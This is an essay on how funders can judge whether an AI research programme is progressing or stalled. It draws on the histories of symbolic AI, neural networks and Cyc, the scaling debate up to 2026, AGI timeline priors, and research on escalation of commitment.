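AI researchers often build machines without a theory that predicts what those machines will be able to do. *The Denario project* (2025) asks whether a programme can be progressive without a theoretical core that people understand. For a funder's purposes it can, because unexpected abilities in a machine can count as progress, as unexpected facts predicted by a theory do. Four signs can help a funder judge such a programme.

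One criterion is *capabilities that nobody built in by hand*. If programmers write a chess program and it plays chess, they have confirmed only that they know how to write one. If it also learned to prove theorems, their method would probably be more general than they had assumed.

*Forecasts met* are the closest equivalent to Lakatos's confirmed predictions. The forecasts should come from the programme's supporters and include a date and a measurable result, because a vague forecast cannot be proved wrong.

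*Falling cost per result* helps distinguish better methods from bigger budgets. If each improvement costs far more than the last, a programme can keep breaking records until its sponsors run out of money. But cheaper computers reduce costs even for a method that will never reach its goal.

Lastly, *obstacles should change rather than recur*. In a stalled programme, researchers meet the same problem in every new project instead of solving it and moving on to a different one. Lakatos made a related complaint about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had begun by asking how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought a programme was degenerating if its members solved only problems they had created themselves.

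### Symbolic AI in 1973

*Symbolic AI* tries to produce intelligence by giving a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols, such as words or logical statements. Two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, forecast in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In 1963 DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that included its AI group, and then about $3 million a year into the 1970s.

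Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess the results. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He saw value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but very little in the general-purpose work on robots and reasoning that was meant to connect the two.

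Lighthill blamed what he called the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that considers 30 options at each of ten steps has to examine 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. At a million a second this takes almost 19 years, and an eleventh step makes it 30 times longer. Programmers could avoid the explosion in a small artificial world by telling the program which options to ignore, but they had to do this again for each new subject.

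The four signs would have supported his diagnosis. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss toy blocks in ordinary English, but Winograd had described their world to it in advance. Simon and Newell's ten years had passed without a computer becoming chess champion or proving an important new theorem. In 1966, after the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, an American committee had found that it was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. Researchers met the combinatorial explosion in game playing, theorem proving and robot planning.

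Anyone who followed these signs would have stopped funding general-purpose symbolic AI and kept the narrower projects. British funding did shrink, and only a few universities continued substantial work. This was sound advice about general intelligence, since the most capable systems of 2026 came from a different approach, but it would have been too pessimistic about useful products. By the mid-1980s, a program of hand-written rules that configured computer orders was saving the manufacturer DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Britain returned to the field in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for advanced computing, including AI.

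Chess also shows that better hardware may eventually overcome a recurring obstacle. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching faster, 29 years after the date Simon and Newell had predicted. The win did not bring machines much closer to general intelligence, which was the goal of Simon and Newell's programme.

### Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated an early one, the *perceptron*, in 1958 with US Navy money. After about fifty trials, a simulated perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times' *New Navy Device Learns by Doing* (1958) reported that the Navy expected a later machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.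 A first reading machine was supposed to take about a year and cost $100,000.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that networks with a single trainable layer had severe limits. A unit in such a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input must be enough by itself, so the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both exceed *θ*. The unit must stay off when neither input is on, so *θ* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ also exceeds *θ*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, however long it is trained.

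A funder in 1970 would have seen one encouraging sign, because the perceptron had learned distinctions that nobody had programmed. But the forecasts had failed, and the perceptron had now been proven unable to do many tasks. It was right to drop single-layer perceptrons as a route to general intelligence, but a mistake to drop neural networks altogether. Adding a layer removes the limit in the example above. Minsky and Papert suspected that more layers would not help much in general, but they had not proved it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how backpropagation could train multilayer networks.

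The harder decision came around 2000. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had taught networks to read handwriting, and banks were using them to process cheques. But many researchers had moved to *support vector machines*, a rival method that was easier to train and had a clearer mathematical basis. In a 1998 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, the best version of each method misread about one handwritten digit in a hundred. Networks with many layers remained hard to train, and the grander promises of the 1980s had not come true.

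Neural networks still learned useful features by themselves and brought in revenue, but a rival method matched their results with less trouble. A reasonable funder would still have funded a small programme, as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research did from 2004 with a group led by Hinton. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues ran ordinary backpropagation on graphics cards and reduced the error on the same digits to 0.35 per cent, so slow computers had evidently been a large part of the problem.

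Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to identify the contents of photographs. The correct answer was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. They had trained the network for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Google soon bought their three-person company for $44 million.

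Branahl's category fits this case poorly. The obstacle was largely external, as he requires, but neural networks had a rival that seemed to be doing better. Under his second condition, they would therefore have counted as degenerating shortly before their greatest success. A credible explanation for a programme's difficulties may matter more to funders than whether the programme is in the lead.

### Cyc from 1984

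Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies. He thought programs failed outside narrow subjects because they lacked common sense, so he employed people to write ordinary knowledge in a logical language. He expected that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn much of the rest by reading.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in April 1994 with a long list of everyday questions. Asked for a picture of a person at risk of skin cancer, Cyc found one of people lying on a beach, which required some reasoning. But Pratt found large gaps outside the prepared demonstrations, and most of his questions were too hard for the system. Ten years later, Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, took part in the Project Halo test. Its team and two others encoded part of a chemistry textbook, at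 roughly $10,000 a page, and their programs then took an exam. The common-sense knowledge stored in Cyc over twenty years gave it no clear advantage.

In *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu put the project's total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is less than $7 a statement, but this figure is little help in estimating what each new ability cost. Cycorp published few independent tests, so outsiders could not tell whether Cyc was more capable after its second ten million statements than after its first.

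By 1994 a funder had good reason to stop supporting Cyc as a route to general intelligence. People had entered nearly all its knowledge by hand, the date when it was supposed to start learning by reading had arrived, and every new subject needed more manual work. As Cyc grew, its engineers had to separate contradictory statements into different contexts and write special programs to search them quickly. Like Carnap's later problems, many of these difficulties resulted from the programme itself. Finney's harsh judgement of Cyc in 2002 was therefore well founded.

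The advice to stop was right about Lenat's main goal, because language models acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text without anyone listing it. However, Cycorp found paying customers, and Cyc can show the steps of its reasoning, which language models do less reliably. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining the two approaches in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), shortly before Lenat's death. If this works, part of Cyc will have made the kind of comeback Lakatos allowed for.

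| | Symbolic AI, 1973 | Perceptrons, 1970 | Neural networks, 2000 | Cyc, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities not built in | Few | Simple ones | Yes, in narrow tasks | Few |
| Forecasts | Missed | Missed | Mostly missed | Missed |
| Cost per result | High for each new subject | Unclear | Falling, but a rival was easier to use | Unclear, with few tests |
| Obstacles | Recurring | Provably permanent | Partly recurring | Recurring |
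| Reasonable decision | Keep only narrow projects | Drop the single-layer design | Keep a small programme | Stop funding the general goal |
| Was it right? | Yes for general intelligence | Yes, if limited to that design | Yes | Yes for general intelligence |

This record makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because anyone who applies them now already knows what happened. Programmes are also easier to define afterwards, and Lakatos himself admitted that people can identify a hard core only with hindsight (Allan, 2016, *Imre Lakatos*). In 1970, a critic who called the perceptron programme a dead end would have been right if the programme meant single-layer networks, but wrong if it meant networks of simple units that learn.

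### The scaling wall

People who argue about whether language models have stalled face the same difficulty. The research programme could rest on the narrow belief that pretraining ever larger models on more text will lead to general intelligence, or on the broader belief that large neural networks keep improving when developers train them by general methods with more compute.

Evidence against the narrow belief appeared in November 2024. The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model had improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had helped start the boom in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

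OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for it as for the earlier GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service within months. In an AI association's survey published that March, 76 per cent of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. When GPT-5 appeared in August, Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

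By then developers had changed their method. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a competition exam for American secondary-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. The change of method passes Lakatos's test, although a critic could call it a rescue because developers turned to it as pretraining became less rewarding. OpenAI published curves showing that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. These implied that a larger effort would do better, and three months later o1's successor, o3, did much better.

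The critics were therefore largely right about the narrow belief, at least at the budgets of the time. Larger pretraining runs still helped, but without other improvements they no longer helped enough to justify their cost. The broader programme had kept its hard core and changed its protective belt.

### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale, on which Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The supposed wall falls within this faster period. But the index cannot measure how useful a point is, and it covers only abilities that somebody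 has managed to test.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then estimates each system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

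The horizon also grew faster than the earlier trend predicted. In March 2025, METR had found that it doubled about every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was almost four times that long.

The measurements have become less precise as the systems have improved. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length. An earlier correction to its method, in March 2026, lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. A correction of that size is too small to reduce a 200-fold rise to a stall. But if the horizon had stopped growing after Claude Mythos Preview, METR might not have detected it with these tasks.

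ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something new, using small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, leading models all scored under 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

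This is fast progress on a test meant to defeat memorisation. Earlier versions followed the same pattern. Models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in 2025, and passed most of it within a year. An optimist would say that models are overcoming a series of different obstacles, each faster than the last, while a sceptic would say that the same obstacle keeps recurring, because models fail at unfamiliar tasks until developers have had time to prepare for them. The low opening scores do not settle this, since the designers choose puzzles that current models cannot solve. A better test would be a set of new tasks that nobody had selected for difficulty, and that developers saw only after the models had attempted them.

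Language models do well on the other signs. They can translate, write code and solve puzzles without developers having programmed each skill separately. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used much smaller training runs to accurately predict GPT-4's error in guessing text. Costs have fallen steeply. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that o3 needed about $4,500 a puzzle to score 88 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024. By early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent for 52 cents a puzzle. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar puzzles, so Zahar's rule applies here too.

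*Hallucination*, the confident invention of false facts, is the clearest recurring obstacle. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of OpenAI's questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for o1, although o3 was the better reasoner. Researchers at OpenAI later attributed the problem partly to tests that reward a lucky guess more than an answer of "I don't know".

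### The doubts of LeCun and Marcus

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments is that errors compound. A language model produces its answer piece by piece. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand pieces succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. The formula is correct, but *e* can change, and a model that notices its mistakes can recover from them. If failures occur at a constant rate within a task, the rise in METR's horizon from 3.5 minutes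 to 12 hours means that this rate fell about 200-fold.

Under the same assumption, a system that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about four hours 80 per cent of the time, and would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer who needs a correct result every time would therefore see much less progress than the 12-hour figure suggests.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to reason. LeCun's forecasts have been mixed. In 2022 he said no future language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but models were soon answering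 such questions correctly. His broader claim, that machines need world models to act competently in physical surroundings, remains open. No world model has yet overtaken language models across a wide range of tasks, so LeCun's programme does not yet satisfy Lakatos's rule for replacing another.

Marcus thinks that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and progress has not stalled since. But he was right to expect that hallucinations would persist. He can also point out that developers now connect their models to calculators, search tools and ordinary programs. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness. If the best systems increasingly depend on software outside the model, the programme that succeeds may be closer to his than its builders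 acknowledge. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that it was.

### Progress and its destination

By these signs, language models had not stalled by late 2026. That does not show that they will lead to superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, repeated his brother Stuart's comparison of such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey keeps finding new branches and might correctly predict how high it will be in an hour, but it cannot climb higher than the tree.

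Language models might run out of training tasks that people can mark. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics, programming and games, and most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from these subjects. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also includes general wisdom and social skills, where it may take years to tell whether an answer was good. If training on checkable problems improves judgement in other areas, the current approach may go much further. If it does not, developers could produce systems that are better at mathematics than any person but only mediocre at diplomacy.

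The comparison with the tree has a weakness, since a monkey cannot redesign its route, whereas AI systems already help researchers develop new methods. Those methods might remove a limit that would have stopped the original approach. Continued progress is therefore some evidence that superintelligence is achievable, but it is much stronger evidence about the next year or two than about the final goal.

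## When years without success justify moving resources

If language models stopped improving, funders would have to decide how many years without success to accept before moving their money. Each such year makes it more likely that a programme is a dead end. How much more likely depends on how soon a sound programme would have succeeded.

### What a failed year is worth

Suppose that a funder thinks at the outset that a programme has a chance *d* of being a dead end. Otherwise it will succeed at a steady rate *r* a year, so a sound programme has still not succeeded after *T* years with probability e^(−*rT*). A dead end has certainly not succeeded. After *T* failed years, the chance that the programme is a dead end is therefore

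*d*/(*d* + (1 − *d*)e^(−*rT*)).

If *d* is 20 per cent, the formula gives these results.

| Success rate of a sound programme | After 20 failed years | After 40 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 40% | 65% |
| 1% a year | 23% | 27% |

Years without success count against a research programme only to the extent that people had reason to expect success in that time. Years when computers lacked the power the programme needed hardly count. But anyone who shared Yudkowsky's confident 2001 forecast of a Singularity by 2020 had a good deal to reconsider when 2021 arrived without one.

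The calculation is easier with odds. A sound programme with a 5 per cent chance of success each year has an even chance of succeeding within about 14 years. Each time that period passes without success, the odds of a dead end double. A funder who starts with odds of one to four reaches one to two after 14 years and even odds after 28.

The formula assumes that a sound programme is as likely to succeed next year as it was in its first. That is wrong if researchers are working through a limited list of possibilities. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine someone looking for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If *L* is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and *n* is the number of drawers, then after *i* empty drawers the chance that it is in the desk is (*n* − *i*)*L*/(*n*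 − *iL*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the searcher is right to become less confident that the item is in the desk but keener to open the next drawer. A researcher who says "we have never been closer" and a funder who says "I have never been more doubtful" may both be correct. By contrast, if a solvable problem has a steady 5 per cent chance of being solved each year, the chance of success in the next year falls from 4 per cent at the start to 3 per cent after 20 failed years and less than 2 per cent after 40.

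A funder should ask how many untested versions of an idea are left and whether the researchers can add more. Chall describes how physicists kept working on supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. When an experiment ruled out one version, they could move to another, and some versions involve energies that no existing accelerator can reach. Because a programme like that can always add another version, a failure never raises the next one's chance of success by much.

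### Counting the years since 1956

Nobody knows *r* for artificial general intelligence, but one way to estimate it uses only the number of years in which people have tried and failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. He assumed that, before the first attempt, every chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. After *N* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is then 1/(*N* + 2).

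Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) counted 64 years without success by 2020. For that count, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by 2036. By 2026 there had been 70 years without success, so the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance for the next year and a 12 per cent chance by 2036.

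Davidson thought these figures were too high because the rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. If each month counts as an attempt, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent. The choice of unit matters much less after seven decades of failure, since counting in months still gives 12 per cent by 2036, but the initial optimism still affects the result.

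His alternative, a *semi-informative prior*, starts with a much lower chance of success in the first year. He chose 1 in 300 and considered anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable, based on several loose comparisons. One was with 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had deliberately pursued, which took a median of 75 years. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + *n*). The 64 years of failure to 2020 therefore lowered the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 came to 4 per cent.

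Davidson also tried defining an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers had done, or in the compute behind the largest systems, instead of as a year. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many attempts. His estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work and 15 per cent when he counted compute. After weighing the methods, he gave a central estimate of 8 per cent and a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

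Counting effort rather than years is also fairer to a stalled programme. The computing power of advanced AI systems barely grew in the 1970s and early 1980s, so by this measure researchers made few attempts then. Twenty years without success would be much stronger evidence of a dead end if compute had grown fivefold a year throughout.

In the full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson also allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible. If someone in 1956 had put that chance at 20 per cent, the failures up to 2020 would have raised it as follows.

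| Chance of success in the first year, if AGI is possible | Chance in 2020 that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

In the last case, the dead-end formula gives a much higher figure than Davidson's. If the chance of success is fixed at 10 per cent a year, 64 failures raise the chance of a dead end from 20 to 99 per cent. Davidson's figure is lower because his method does not treat the success rate as known. Failure may mean that AGI is impossible or only that it is harder than people thought, and each explanation accounts for some of the evidence. A funder who is unsure how hard a problem is should therefore be slower to call a programme a dead end than the simple formula suggests.

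### When there is partial progress to examine

Laplace's rule and Davidson's method use only one fact about results, that AGI has not arrived. They would give the same answer for two programmes that had made the same number of attempts, even if one had solved nine-tenths of its problems and the other had solved none. Davidson acknowledged this, and noted that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important kind.

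The omission can make the estimate too high or too low. In 2020 the method gave AGI some chance of arriving almost immediately, although no existing system was close. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent, partly because fewer years would remain. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so anyone who followed the method would have lowered their estimate during the years in which AI systems improved fastest.

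Most large goals also require several steps. Suppose a sound programme must complete three steps in order and takes 20 years on average, the same as a programme with a steady 5 per cent chance of success each year. If the funder again starts by putting the chance of a dead end at 20 per cent, and knows only that the work is unfinished, that estimate changes as follows:

| Failed years | One step | Three steps |
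|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 37% |
| 40 | 65% | 80% |

When a research programme must complete several steps, years without success matter less early on, because nobody could have expected it to finish so soon, and more later, because a sound programme would rarely be so unlucky at every step.

Tracking milestones is better than counting years. If a sound programme is four times as likely as a dead end to reach a milestone by a given date, reaching it by then divides the odds of a dead end by four. A funder who put the probability of a dead end at 65 per cent after 40 years would lower it to 32 per cent. A milestone that a dead end is just as likely to reach should not change the estimate.

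### How weak the expected rates are

All these calculations need an estimate of how soon a sound programme would succeed, and people have been bad at making one. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Forecasters often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

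Armstrong and Sotala expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor because experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody has been able to learn from predicting the wrong year. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that people can schedule work fairly well when it mainly takes money and labour, but not when it needs a new insight.

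One of Armstrong and Sotala's best-known findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had used the wrong column of their spreadsheet. That column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title.

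Armstrong then grouped the predictions by profession. Among predictions from people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people outside both fields and futurism. The most optimistic group is also the one that would receive the money. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so a funder who asks only AGI researchers will hear short estimates.

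Luke Muehlhauser reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Judging by eye from a chart of published forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had become about one year later every year. If supporters always say that success is 20 years away, their programme can never miss its deadline.

The chance of a dead end depends greatly on the size of the disagreement. This table shows that chance after 40 failed years, again starting from 20 per cent.

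| Time by which a sound programme had an even chance | Chance of a dead end after 40 failed years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% |
| 20 years | 50% |
| 50 years | 30% |
| 100 years | 25% |

All four waiting times fall within the range that serious forecasters have given for AGI. A programme's supporters should state how long they expect to wait, and how much compute they expect to need, before they receive the money.

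### A small share early or everything late

An alternative is worth funding whenever the next dollar would do more good there than in the main programme. This is often true while the main programme is still more likely to succeed, so a funder does not have to believe that it is a dead end before paying for an alternative.

Suppose a foundation has the same budget every year for 40 years. It estimates that its main programme has a 20 per cent chance of being a dead end and its backup a 50 per cent chance, and the two are independent. A sound programme succeeds at a rate of 5 per cent a year if it receives the whole budget. If it receives a share *s*, the rate is 5 per cent times the square root of *s*, because the first dollars pay for the best people and the most promising experiments. A programme with a tenth of the budget therefore succeeds at about a third of the full rate.

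| Plan | Chance that at least one programme succeeds within 40 years |
|---|---|
| Everything on the main programme | 69% |
| Everything moves to the backup after 20 years | 66% |
| Everything moves at the best possible time, after 34 years | 70% |
| The backup receives 10% throughout | 76% |
| The backup receives 28% throughout | 77% |
| The backup receives 50% throughout | 75% |

Moving the whole budget to a backup programme after 20 years without success is worse than never moving it. By then the main programme has a 40 per cent chance of being a dead end, but the untried backup still has a 50 per cent chance of being one. Moving the whole budget at the best possible time raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Giving the backup a tenth of the budget from the beginning raises it by six, and any share between 10 and 50 per cent works about as well.

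The best share follows from comparing what the next dollar does in each programme. In this example the gain from a little more money is proportional to the chance that a programme is sound, divided by the square root of its share. When the backup has 10 per cent, the next dollar does almost twice as much good there. The two gains are equal when

0.8/√(1 − *s*) = 0.5/√*s*,

which gives a share of 28 per cent.

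This result depends on the first dollars being the most productive. If progress were proportional to money, a tenth of the budget for 40 years would buy the same progress as the whole budget for the last four years. Both plans would then have a 70 per cent chance, and starting early would have no advantage. In real research an early start usually helps, because a new field has to train people and learn from slow experiments, and a sudden increase in funding can't speed up either much.

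Supporters of a failing programme often say that nobody should have expected success so soon. In the example, they might say that even a sound programme would have only a 1 per cent chance of success each year. If they are right, 40 failed years are little evidence of a dead end. But a chance that low also means that the next dollar does less good in their programme, and that the foundation should have given about 91 per cent of its budget to the backup from the start.

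### Spreading researchers across approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar argument about people in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist works on the method that looks most likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one, even though some would be more useful working on another. Kitcher suggested that ambition can correct this.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods, only one of which can be right. The favourite has a 60 per cent chance of success with all ten working on it and 59 per cent with nine. A single researcher on the other method has a 10 per cent chance. If one person moves, the group's chance of success rises from 60 to 69 per cent, but someone who only asks which method is more likely to be right will stay. Someone who wants to win a prize may move, because each of the ten working on the favourite has a 6 per cent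 chance of being the one who succeeds, while the person who leaves has 10 per cent.

This works only if one person can afford to try the unpopular method. A mathematician can, but a researcher who needs thousands of chips has to persuade an employer, who may want to copy what rivals are doing. When research is this expensive, funders have to create the division of labour. Lakatos would have supported this, since he thought rival programmes should start competing as early as possible. Chall adds that Lakatos thought even sceptics had a reason to develop the less promising rival, because doing so would expose its weaknesses.

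A small programme also keeps an option open. If a foundation closes its backup programme and later needs it, the equipment may be gone and the people may have changed careers. The revival of neural networks depended on a few groups that had kept working on them while they were unfashionable.

Nuclear weapons provide a well-documented case of lost knowledge. In the 2000s the American government needed more of a classified material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process added nearly $70 million and at least a year to the refurbishment. The engineers at least knew that someone had made the material before, an assurance that people who rebuild an abandoned research field don't have.

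The price of keeping a backup option open is easy to compare with its value. A team that costs $5 million a year costs $100 million over 20 years. If closing it would delay a later programme by ten years, and there is a 30 per cent chance of needing that programme, keeping the team is worthwhile when the head start is worth more than about $333 million. This calculation excludes the value of what the team would learn about whether the backup works.

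### Why funders stay too long

People who chose a programme are often poor judges of when to leave it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as an executive of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then showed them five years of results, good or bad, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the divisions.

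| | The chosen division did well | The chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student made the first choice | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

The students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. There can be good reasons to spend more on a division in trouble, but those reasons would also apply to students who had inherited the problem, and those students gave $3.7 million less. The difference therefore seems to come from wanting to justify the earlier choice.

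Money already spent also makes people more likely to continue a project. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A rival had begun selling a better and cheaper one. When the company had already spent $9 million of the $10 million it needed, 85 per cent of respondents chose to spend the last million, but only 17 per cent would put a million into the same plane when the company had spent nothing.

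These experiments used imaginary money and put nobody's job at risk, but real organisations behave in a similar way. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed Californian banks over nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. This suggests that people find it easier to reduce funding for a programme they did not choose. New managers may also write off loans because they can blame their predecessors, so the study does not prove that the old managers were biased.

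### Review dates and failure conditions

An obvious remedy is to decide in advance when to review a programme and what would count as failure. Itamar Simonson and Staw tested this and several other remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), where students managed the marketing of a disappointing product. The students put less money into the product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, or if they expected others to judge them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

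But a fixed limit can make people stop too soon. Chip Heath found in *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) that people who had set a budget for a project often abandoned it when the budget ran out, even when finishing it would have been worth the extra cost. A limit on total spending is therefore a poor failure condition, because it depends on money that is already gone rather than on what further spending would achieve.

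Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, object to deadlines altogether, including the "alarm clock" that other economists had suggested for ending research that drags on. In their model, a researcher can try many projects, at most one of which will work, and starts with the cheapest. As in the search of the desk, each failure makes each remaining project more likely to work, but makes success less likely overall. If the innovation starts with a 50 per cent chance of being possible, that chance falls to 33 per cent once half the projects have failed, but each remaining project is a third more likely to work than it was at the start.

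Benkert and Letina prove that a researcher who has good reason to start such a search never has good reason to stop before finding the answer. Since later projects cost more and more, the researcher tries fewer each year, and spending eventually falls towards zero. They conclude that outsiders who see only a long run of failures may shut down sensible research, and that people should look at how intensely a search continues as well as whether it continues.

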